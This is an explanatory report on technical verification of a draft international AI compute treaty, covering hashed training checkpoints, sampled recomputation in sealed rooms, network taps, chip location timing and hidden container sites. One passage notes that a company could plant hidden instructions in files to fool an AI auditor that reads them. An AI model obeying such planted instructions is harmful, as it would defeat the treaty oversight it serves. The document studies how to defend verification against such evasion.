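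A verifier has to know a site's address and chip count, and a spy can use both. Rivals can already find the largest sites and estimate their capacity, so declaring those sites gives little away. How much other information helps a spy depends on how the verifier checks it. A day's total electricity use indicates whether the chips were busy. A meter that took thousands of readings a second might help a spy work out what the chips were computing, so a treaty would have to limit how often the meter records.

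The verifier needs a few numbers about the model and its training, with proof that they are true, but not the full design. Engineers often estimate the computation in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 60 times the limit in the draft treaty. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need less computation.

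Code is the hardest item to keep from the verifier. A computer can check a limit on the amount of computation without anyone reading the program. But the draft treaty also restricts training methods, and somebody would have to judge whether unfamiliar code used a forbidden one. An AI model might read the code instead. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, describes a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. A company could try to fool the auditor with instructions hidden in the files.

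### How long a copy takes

The size of a model gives its owner some protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table compares how long a thief would need to send out that file and a page of notes on a training method, about 2,000 characters long.

| Speed of the connection | One-terabyte model | Page of notes |
|---|---|---|
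| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Less than two millionths of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | Less than a fiftieth of a second |
| 1 kilobit a second | About 250 years | 16 seconds |

RAND's proposed limits on outgoing data would increase the time needed to copy out a model's weights from 13 minutes to 93 days, giving the company time to notice the theft. A thief could halve that time by rounding each parameter to half a byte, with some loss in the model's quality, so the company would still have to monitor the connection.

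Data can also leave through radio signals or patterns in the power supply. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold these hidden channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At that speed a thief could not realistically steal the weights, but could still send out the page of notes before anyone reacted. A company that wants to protect its training methods must make sure that nothing the verifier controls can both read them and communicate with the outside.

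A hash takes up 32 bytes whatever the size of the file. A verifier who held the hashes of 30,000 checkpoints would have less than a megabyte of data and could not recover any of the weights from it.

### Checking a declared run

Suppose a company declares a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the draft treaty's ban, and divides it into 30,000 segments, each made up of many small adjustments to the weights. The company saves the weights at the start and end of every segment and records which data the model processed in between. It also saves the optimiser state, the training program's running record of recent adjustments, because nobody could repeat the segment exactly without it.

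The company then commits to these records by hashing them. Changing a single bit of a file gives a completely different hash, so the company can't alter a record later without the verifier noticing. *SciCheck* (2026), a design for checking scientific training runs, arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. The program hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. The verifier needs only the root at this stage. To prove later that a segment's record belonged to a tree of 30,000, the company would need to show only 15 other hashes, or 480 bytes.

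A root is 64 characters when written out, so a company could hand it over on paper. A site built to the SL5 draft could therefore make the commitment without opening an outside connection.

The verifier learns which segments to check only after receiving the root. If the company knew the choice in advance, it could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* uses random numbers that do not exist until after the commitment, such as those derived from the next entry in a public blockchain. Two governments could also generate the numbers together by each choosing a secret number, exchanging hashes of them, and then revealing the numbers, whose sum would select the segments. Neither could steer the result without knowing the other's number.

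Keeping every checkpoint until the end would take 30,000 terabytes for the weights alone. *SciCheck* reduces storage by having the scientist commit at the end of each epoch (a full pass through the training data), keep the segments that the draw selects and delete the others. Developers of large language models may go through most of their data only once, so a treaty would need shorter intervals, such as a day. A verifier who became suspicious a year later could not ask for a segment that had been deleted.

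The company takes the chosen records into a sealed room at its own site. Computers there confirm that the records match the root, load the starting checkpoint, repeat the segment with the recorded data and compare the result with the declared one. Rechecking 1 percent of this run takes 10^22 FLOP, which would take 128 H100 chips about a day, based on figures from Scher and colleagues.

The room can also check smaller pieces of a training run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026) describes a way to check work on proprietary models a few layers and a few training steps at a time. A program in a protected part of a processor first compares the hashes, then recomputes the layers' output and checks that it is close enough to the recorded value. It also checks the adjustments to the weights. The program outputs "pass" or "fail", and a treaty could require that nothing else leave the room.

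### What a small sample can catch

If the room rechecks 1 percent of the segments, each false segment has a 99 percent chance of going undetected. The chance that 300 false segments all go undetected is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the room has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. That chance falls to 63 percent for 100 false segments and 1 percent for a single one.

In the example, 300 segments contain 10^22 FLOP, the amount above which the draft treaty requires monitoring. A company that diverted that much computation from a declared run would probably be caught. If it falsified only ten segments, it would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding detection, but would gain only a thirtieth as much computation.

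The chance of discovery needed to deter cheating also depends on what a government stands to lose or gain. Cankaya assumes that a government breaking the treaty wants to stay hidden, so it loses if even one attempt comes to light. If discovery would do it great harm, a much lower chance of discovery might deter it. But a government that expected a decisive advantage from one secret model might accept the risk.

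All this assumes that the room's checks can distinguish a false segment from an honest one, which is difficult because chips round off numbers as they calculate. The rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add the numbers, so honest runs on different hardware can end with slightly different weights. *OVIG* (June 2026), a design for companies that pay someone else to train their models, accepts any result within a set boundary. *SciCheck* measures the difference in weights relative to how far they moved during the segment. Loosening the boundary reduces false accusations but makes cheating easier.

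Cankaya prefers to reproduce the rounding errors exactly. To allow this, the company would record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many items they processed together. He has demonstrated this for producing answers, on a model with about four billion parameters, but not for training.

Recomputation can show that each checkpoint follows from the one before it, but not that the company described the first one truthfully. A company could begin with a model it had already trained in secret and declare it untrained. The verifier could prevent this by requiring the company to generate the starting weights from a random number that both sides helped choose. If the company declared an update to an existing model, it would also have to show the records of the earlier run.

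### Green lights for warheads

Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A treaty that limited warheads, rather than the missiles that carry them, might require inspectors to confirm that a closed container held a real warhead. They could measure the radiation from the plutonium or uranium inside, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead was built. An information barrier takes the measurement and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

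Cankaya cites two systems, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents. CIVET analyses the measurement with jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and the inspectors receive only a go or no-go result. TRIS uses custom circuits to perform one operation on a compressed version of the measurement.

Each side has reason to distrust an information barrier that the other could have altered. The host worries that the barrier records or transmits the secret, as the relays for UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq reportedly did. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light whatever is in the container. A saboteur can alter a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya concludes that three decades of research have produced no electronics that both sides could trust,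 apart from extremely simple chips. No arms control treaty has put an information barrier into regular use.

The warhead work supports using a yes-or-no answer, but it is a poor guide to the equipment needed to check a training run. A warhead detector can be simple because it performs one fixed test on one kind of object. Repeating a training segment requires powerful AI chips and a lot of software, which are the hardest kinds of equipment to vouch for.

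### A room with three sets of computers

Cankaya proposes putting at least three small clusters in the sealed room, so that the two sides don't have to trust the same machine. The company trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies a third. All the clusters receive the same records and repeat the same work, and no answer leaves the room until their results match. The room might be as small as three server racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than a whole data centre.

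Both sides need to trust only simple parts with no computing circuits. The most important is a splitter, in which two glass fibres are fused so that light entering one leaves through both. It lets the company see exactly what the verifier receives. The verifier's requests enter the room along a link that carries light in only one direction. The design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides is largely made of glass.

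The verifier's cluster could still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light it sends. The company therefore runs a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes such patterns. A splitter sends a copy of the relayed signal back to the verifier's cluster, so it can detect any change the company made.

The AI chips in the room may be unsafe, even for the side that brought them. Each side therefore controls its chips with a much simpler computer. This computer gives the chips the inputs of a segment but not the declared result, because a tampered chip that had the result could return it without doing the work.

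The verifier's cluster could still leak information through deliberate faults, because it can read the weights and the code while it is working. Someone could program it to give a wrong answer whenever the code contained a particular technique, and the verifier would learn from the failed check that the technique was there. Each fault leaks one bit. Stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take 8 trillion faults, but a few bits could reveal something valuable about a rival's methods. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if there are more.

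The sealed room is one kind of mutually trusted data centre, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines as a facility that all parties consider secure enough not to leak information about the work it repeats. Such a data centre could also stand on shared ground and serve many companies. That would leave fewer rooms to guard, but companies would have to send their weights there. A company at SL5 would find a room on its own site easier to accept because no weights leave.

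The SL5 draft's rule on signed code would require the company to approve the verifier's program before it runs. The verifier's cluster would not necessarily violate RAND's ban on foreign access to training methods if no foreign official could get readable information out of the room.

### What the other chips were doing

A company could pass every check on its declared training run and still use its spare chips for a forbidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats accounting for all the work at known data centres as a separate task from checking what a company has declared.

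*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that taps the cables between a data centre's chips and the outside world, hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The company receives a copy of the hashes through a splitter and recalculates each one to make sure no other information is hidden in it. The verifier then picks hashes at random, and the company must show, inside a sealed room, that its declared work explains the original traffic. According to the paper, if 0.1 percent of reports were false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting false reports.

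The device also rewrites parts of the traffic that a cheater could use to smuggle out results, such as the arbitrary numbers at the start of a connection. This makes a secret run inside the building less useful, because the company could not easily get the model out through the tapped cables, but it does not directly prevent one. Guards would still have to stop someone from carrying the model out on disks.

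This design is better suited to data centres that answer customers' questions than to those that train models. Answers are mostly text, which takes up little data. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data, and Cankaya expects verifiers would have to either enclose the whole training cluster behind the taps or sample the traffic between chips.

A verifier could also limit connections instead of analysing them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside. The slow links would be enough to deliver text but not to train one large model across many groups. Scher and colleagues include such limits in their draft treaty. These limits also make it slower to copy weights out, which helps the company's security staff. They wouldn't suit a site permitted to carry out large training runs.

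To check chips that are supposed to be idle, the verifier could fill their memory with random data and later ask for pieces of it. A chip that had used the space for something else could not reply in time. According to Cankaya, filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks hours.

### Chips that vouch for themselves

Chips could report their own work, which could make many external devices unnecessary. Each chip would sign its reports with the identity key that the SL5 draft already calls for. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips have a version of this feature.

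A chip's signed statements work well when the customer trusts the manufacturer and nobody can tamper with the chip. In an AI treaty, the inspected company or its government has the chip in its own building and may have years to extract the signing key, which would let it sign false statements. A Chinese verifier would also have to trust an American manufacturer. Baker and colleagues think chips with built-in checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they say the method still has unsolved technical problems and companies might have to replace insecure chips.

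### What worked by December 2026

*AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could gather reliable evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. They covered most of the methods above, but a method that works on its own is still far from a working treaty system.

Network taps are the most familiar equipment. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its traffic, partly to meet legal requirements. No one expects a hostile government to attack those devices from inside the building. The tap by Cankaya and colleagues is still a design, but they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from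 traffic. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built a fixed circuit that does this, which would be harder to attack.

Engineers have also built a small prototype of the gate that holds back a computer's output until another device has checked it. In this prototype, TrustGuard, a simple circuit checks the work of a much more complicated processor and controls what it sends out. However, TrustGuard relies on one trusted circuit and not on rivals checking each other.

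*SciCheck*, *OVIG* and *Trusting What You Cannot See* deal with ordinary cheating, such as a scientist who reports a run that never happened or a contractor who skips part of the work. A government could spend far more on defeating the check. *OVIG* explicitly excludes attacks that target the optimiser state. A related problem, which Baker and colleagues list as open, is detecting code and data designed to pass partial recomputation while hiding something else.

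A zero-knowledge proof might eventually remove the need for a sealed room. It lets someone verify that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the secret inputs. The company would produce the proof on its own machines, so the verifier's equipment would never touch the weights. Producing the proof takes a great deal of extra computing. In one test described by Cankaya, one AI chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 300 proofs would take one chip almost three days, or 100 chips 40 minutes.

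A zero-knowledge proof at the tested scale would be affordable, but a one-trillion-parameter model is about 77 times as large as the one tested, and the test covered answering rather than training. Zero-knowledge proofs also work with whole numbers, which makes it hard to reproduce the rounding errors of AI chips. Most existing systems keep the weights secret but require the company to publish the model's architecture.

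Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority of verification methods needed years of research. They also pointed out that governments could often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. A company at SL5 would find this especially hard to accept. If governments wanted a treaty before the equipment was ready, they would have to choose between more intrusive inspections and less certainty.

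### What a yes or no still gives away

The sealed room would not stop a series of narrow reports from revealing the timing of a laboratory's experiments, a leak described in Daley's War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* (2026). Daley adds that records of when chips were available or broken could show how reliable a country's computing is. A verifier who received a root every day of a run would know when training started and stopped. If several runs ended after a few days, he might guess that the experiments had failed.

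The company could reveal less through the roots by handing one over every day, hashing random data on days with no training. But the verifier could compare the dates of the checks with satellite pictures of the cooling equipment. The number of hashes from a network tap might also show how busy a data centre was unless the device produced them at a steady rate.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability". The verifier should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Cankaya's design does quite well on collection and disclosure, because the company recalculates every hash and sees every message that leaves the room. It does less well on what the verifier keeps, because the company could destroy the memory of the verifier's cluster after each check but could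 not make a foreign government delete its copy of the hashes and dates.

Filterability also has limits that no design can remove, because cooperative rules cannot control what an intelligence service infers by combining the answers with other information. Daley notes that recent work has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but that this does not show the same can be done for a whole system facing a hostile state. He therefore wants companies, chip makers, government agencies and independent scientists to jointly test what systems detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning.

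Daley fears that without such tests, a company worried about leaks would provide less data, leaving the rival less certain. Opponents of the treaty in the rival's government would then use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which would make the company worry more. This is a persuasive account of how negotiations could fail, but it doesn't show that they must. Governments have accepted imperfect verification before, including in 1972, when neither side had inspectors.

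Speed matters as much as secrecy. Daley argues that if the verifier detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model, the result is "information, not a warning". Checks should therefore take place during training. But the largest companies could finish a run of the banned size within hours, so even daily checks would come too late. For the largest sites, a treaty would need to combine recomputation with either limits on connections or advance permission for each run.

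Daley points out that models that reason at length can gain abilities by using more computation when they answer, without a new training run. So a verifier could correctly confirm that a company had stayed under the training limit while its systems kept improving.

### Chips outside the system

None of these methods can check a chip that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared chips out of their design. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into watching declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips will become impossible first as dangerous training needs less computation. Known chips will remain as easy to watch as before, and only a few factories make new ones, but smaller hidden sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

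Many AI chips already have unclear owners. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. It identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with satellites and spies could find more.

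Koopmanschap and Barten also put the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 4,500 chips, a tenth of one percent of the untraced total, would be less than half that size. If those chips were about as fast as H100s, they could finish a run of the banned size in under three days.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide chips under the sea and whether heat, noise or the structures themselves would reveal them. When that work began, it was unclear whether anyone could build such sites at the scale needed to train the most advanced models.

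However convincing the checks at a company's declared sites are, a rival government will still want to know what else exists. An honest company cannot answer that question by improving its own security or proofs. Location reporting built into chips could help track new ones, but not older chips that someone had already hidden.

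## Chip location checks and data centres with secret addresses

The United States is close to requiring its chipmakers to track the AI chips they export, to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that the same methods could help monitor a future AI agreement. A company that hides its chips' location from spies would then have to let somebody outside know roughly where they were. For the most secretive users, above all armed forces, Harack and colleagues have however proposed a scheme in which a rival would monitor what the chips did without knowing where they were.

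### The American bill and the Chinese summons

The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks in advanced chips for export. By July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed audits at the customer's site and certificates from American owners as alternatives to location checks in the chips. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

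By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or some way to monitor the inventory of chips sent abroad, so an exporter might be able to comply by counting chips instead of tracking their location.

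China objected long before the bill had a chance of passing. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors, remote off switches or spyware, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. China published no evidence of a hidden function in the H20. But a buyer can't easily examine a chip with tens of billions of transistors, and the lawmakers' proposals gave China a reason to ask whether the H20 had one.

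Nvidia then developed tracking software that is separate from the chip. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, customers install the software themselves and can read its code, and it cannot switch chips off. Jacobs also noted that smugglers could decline to install it. In November 2026 Nvidia made the software, called Fleet Intelligence, a condition for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). On 30 November it extended the requirement to all non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a deadline nor a method for checking locations during audits.

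The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about half a percent of the 20 million leading AI chips Epoch AI counted worldwide.

The American rules would apply only to exports, so China would not learn from them where American companies keep their own chips. China would be very unlikely to accept a treaty on those terms. It would want the same information about American sites, and it would not want an American manufacturer to run the checks on Chinese sites.

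### Timing a chip's answer

A verifier can estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its identity key and sends back the signature. The owner can't prepare the answer in advance without knowing the number, and another machine can't answer without the key.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the landmark. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and signing the answer take time.

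This is often enough to enforce an export ban. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the southern tip of Hainan, the Chinese island province, so a chip in Hainan would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre. A reply within 5 milliseconds would rule out Hainan without showing which building the chip was in. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip would have to answer a landmark in Hanoi within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a site across the border.

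*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a verifier can narrow the area by combining several landmarks, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. The precision of the estimate depends on the network. *D-GATE* (2023), a design for restricting where software can run, cites research showing that delay follows distance much less closely in China than in Europe or America. The circles would still be correct there, but they might be too large to be useful.

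An owner can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answers, but making it seem closer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private cables with unusually direct routes could do this. However, this works only if the verifier assumes that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds. A cautious verifier would assume the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and draw the circle at 750 kilometres instead of 500. A more serious attack would be to extract a chip's key and install it in a computer near the landmark. The attacker could also take control of the landmark.

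The equipment is cheap compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the method would take two to four years to develop. Nvidia released its software in May 2026, and according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, it identifies the country where a chip is running. Nobody has shown that it can withstand a government determined to fool it.

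The method also works only if the chip can answer. It cannot locate a chip that is in transit, in a warehouse or switched off. An outside landmark also could not reach the isolated network that the SL5 draft requires for the most valuable models. An inspector could carry a portable landmark into the building, but she would already have to know where the chips were. The signed answers would still help her detect fakes, because a copy without the chip's key could not sign an answer. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers, after shipping the real ones to China.

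### What the checker learns

A single timed answer reveals little to a spy. If it places a chip within 500 kilometres of a landmark, the chip could be anywhere in an area of about 785,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Texas. A landmark much closer to the chip would give a more precise position, so whoever chooses the landmarks' locations also decides how much the checks reveal.

Repeated checks would also reveal when chips were switched off and which ones moved together. The network address a chip replies from might identify the company or building more precisely than the delay does, which matters most for the smaller sites.

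Besides location, Nvidia's software records how busy the chips are, how much data they exchange and how their power use changes, including brief spikes, and sends this to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Operators want these figures to find faults and save electricity, but spies would want them too. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. A treaty that adopted such software would need to remove everything except the signed answer and its timing.

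The chip could reveal even less by working out its own position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-resistant device that would contact landmarks itself, possibly without identifying itself to them, and then prove only that it was in a permitted area. The proof would be worthless if the owner could alter the device, so the device would need much stronger physical protection than chips have now. Scher and Thiergart point out that such a device would largely remove the need to know where a chip was, because the device could enforce the rules wherever the chip went.

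### Sealed containers at undisclosed places

Harack and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole groups of chips. They expect that an army dependent on AI would refuse to give a rival a map of its chips, because the map could help the rival plan cyberattacks even in peacetime. They suggest housing the chips in standard shipping containers, which are common and easy to move, and which some armed forces already use to hide weapons.

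Engineers from both sides would first examine the equipment in the container together, in a facility that both had checked, because either side could suspect tampering if the other tested it alone. They would record which chips the container held and how the chips were connected, install sensors to detect any opening or alteration, and seal it. The host could then take the container anywhere.

The container would keep sending the verifier signed reports about its seal and the chips' work. The reports would pass through the host's network, which would hide where they came from. The chips, switches and sensors would hold separate keys, so a host who extracted one key could not imitate the other components. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the host would have to bring the container back for inspection.

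Parts of this system already exist. Companies have sold data centres in shipping containers for years, recent AI chips can sign messages, and IAEA inspectors routinely leave seals and cameras in plants. But nobody has built the joint inspection facility or a sealed container whose reports two rival governments would trust. Harack and colleagues call the idea "highly speculative".

Avellar and Grunewald also worry about repairs, because nobody could open the container without another visit to the facility. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, whose staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a container with 288 chips would lose one or two a year and could carry on without them. But pumps, power supplies and switches would also fail, and one broken pump could stop every chip in the container.

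### Keeping the count honest

The verifier would know how many containers it had approved and which chips were in each, so the host could not count one container twice. To check that the seals had worked, the verifier could recall containers at random. Avellar and Grunewald propose random recalls for exported chips. An American agency would name a chip by its serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a place such as an American embassy.

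A treaty could give hosts a similar deadline to bring a numbered container to the joint facility. If a host had secretly altered 10 of its 100 containers, recalling 10 at random would give the verifier about a two in three chance of picking at least one altered container. Each recall would also risk exposing the container's secret location, since the verifier's satellites could follow it from the facility. The host could reduce this risk by sending the container through a busy port or rail yard, where it would be one of thousands.

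Undeclared chips would be a harder problem. Under START, a silo launcher outside a declared base was a violation. If approved containers could be anywhere, an analyst who found AI chips in a warehouse could not tell whether they were allowed there. The verifier could name the warehouse and require the host to show that it held an approved container. But this would reveal the location of any approved container there, and a rival who could make unlimited requests might gradually map them all. A treaty would therefore need a yearly quota on these requests, as START had for displays of mobile missiles.

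### Whether the reports betray the place

The verifier could try to locate a container by timing its answers, as an export agency would. The host could prevent this by delaying replies so that they all arrive after exactly 250 milliseconds. Even a signal to the far side of the Earth and back, about 40,000 kilometres, takes only 200 milliseconds in fibre, so the verifier could not work out the distance from the delay. It also could not confirm that the container was still in the host's own country.

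The sensors would be harder to protect. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, then checking when each container's sensors recorded it. A few such events in different places would reveal the container's position. A natural earthquake might work just as well. Its fastest waves travel through the Earth's crust at roughly six kilometres a second, so a vibration sensor that recorded the time to the nearest second could reveal its distance from the earthquake's centre to within several kilometres.

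Harack and colleagues suggest shielding the container, using less precise sensors and blurring the timing of their readings. But a sensor too imprecise to detect an earthquake might also miss somebody drilling through the wall. The container could instead analyse precise readings internally and report only whether the seal was intact. Both sides would then have to trust the electronics inside, a problem that has kept information barriers for warheads out of arms control.

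The host would also have to guard against a hidden transmitter, like those that American technicians reportedly put in the camera relays in Iraq. Radio shielding would help, as long as the container's only connection to the outside was a cable that the host controlled. The verifier's hackers might still trace the reports back through the host's network, so the container would have to send messages of equal size at a constant rate and through changing routes.

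### Power and heat

The container's electricity supply would limit how much the host could hide. Harack and colleagues chose a small unit partly to avoid depending on rare infrastructure, but they do not calculate its power or cooling needs. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips of the generation sold in 2025 uses about 120 kilowatts. Four such racks, with 288 chips, would use about half a megawatt, roughly as much as 400 American homes, and give off nearly all of it as heat.

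A factory or military base could supply that much power without attracting attention, and its other buildings would help to disguise the heat. A remote forest would be a much worse hiding place, because somebody would have to deliver about 3,000 litres of diesel a day to run a generator. One container also holds far fewer than the roughly 10,000 H100s that satellites can reliably detect. A host could spread 10,000 chips over about 35 containers, but 100,000 would take almost 350.

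Records could also expose a site. Donald Trump signed a permitting law on 3 December 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The law requires data centres to report their energy use to a federal agency (Mint, *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*). A government that wanted to hide containers would have to keep them out of such records, for instance by supplying their power through a military base.

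A government can therefore hide the power demand of modest clusters, but not that of the sites that train the largest models. Slow links between containers would also make joint training difficult, although Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will learn to train models across many small sites.

### Whether a rival would accept sites it cannot visit

Harack and colleagues suggest that two governments might allow secret containers only for running finished models, and keep all major training in large data centres at known addresses. A state that broke the agreement would then expose its training sites to attack, while its rival's military AI would mostly survive a first strike. START similarly let each side keep its missiles' positions secret but monitored the factories that made them. The arrangement would reassure a government that thought only training could change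 the balance of power, but would be much less reassuring if models kept gaining abilities by using more computation to answer, as Daley expects.

Even then, the verifier would depend entirely on the reports. If a hidden container stopped sending them, the verifier would not know where to look for it. When a company shuts inspectors out of a known data centre, satellite images can still show whether it is running, and inspectors know where to return.

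The urgency of an inspection depends on how many containers go silent at once. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a container of 288 chips as fast as H100s would need about six weeks to complete a training run of the size that the draft treaty bans, so inspectors could take several days to reach one silent container without much danger. If 100 containers went silent together and their chips could train one model efficiently, they could finish the run in about ten hours.

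A rival might therefore accept a few containers with frequent recalls and a strict limit on how many could be out of contact at once. It would have little reason to accept hundreds, because the host could cut contact with all of them in a crisis and finish a forbidden training run before the first one was due back.

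## Disclosure to a neutral body only

A government could also keep its sites secret from a rival by declaring them only to a neutral body, which receives declarations and inspects on behalf of all parties. This body would know where to send its inspectors, unlike the verifier of a hidden container. How well the arrangement protects a company depends on what the body passes on and whether it can keep the rest secret.

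### What the body would pass on

At one extreme, the body would see everything and report only whether each party was complying. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how this could work for chips. Data-centre operators would send the body a private list of their hardware, including chips, memory, network equipment and cooling systems, much as nuclear plants list their uranium for the IAEA. Krawec thinks companies would be more willing to take part if the list stayed confidential. But she rates the idea's feasibility as low because no international organisation has the power to demand such lists.

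A one-word report is enough when the body finds that a government has complied. If the body reported a breach, the accused government would deny it and the others would ask for evidence, which might include the secrets the body had promised to protect. A treaty could reduce this problem by specifying in advance which facts the body may release when it alleges a breach.

Daley proposes a secretariat that the parties would govern jointly. National laws would require companies to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. The secretariat would receive only narrow extracts about chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request managed access if something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

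Brazil and Argentina, former rivals, set up a joint nuclear inspectorate in 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and their relations had been improving for years, so they had less to hide from each other than the United States and China would.

The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban, by contrast, sends its data and analysis to every member that wants them. The treaty leaves members to judge whether an explosion was nuclear. When complete, the organisation's network will have 337 facilities, most of them stations that listen for explosions underground, underwater and in the air or sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty has not come into force, but the stations recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

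Sharing everything works for the test ban because the data contain few secrets. A station may record a tremor from an explosion thousands of kilometres away, but its host country learns little about its neighbours' industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a similar network for AI, which would collect data on power grids and chip exports, cloud usage patterns, and measurements that companies volunteer. The body could share the grid and export data quite safely, since rivals can already estimate much of this. The cloud data and company measurements could reveal who a company's customers are or when it trains its models, so they would need protection.

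### Sealed lists that open one entry at a time

A government could also commit to a complete list of its sites without giving the list to anyone, including the neutral body. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a way to do this for North Korea. The United States wanted a full declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites early in any disarmament process, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a list of targets if the talks failed. Scher and Thiergart include the method among the cryptographic tools for checking an AI agreement.

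The method uses the same tree of hashes as the records of a training run. Suppose a country has 1,024 sites with AI chips. The government writes an entry for each site, hashes each entry, and combines the hashes in pairs for ten rounds until one remains. It gives this last hash, the root, to the other side.

To open one entry, the government hands over the entry and ten hashes, one for each round. The verifier hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the ten, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If nobody has altered the list, the final result matches the root he already holds. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes. A country with twice as many sites would need one more hash.

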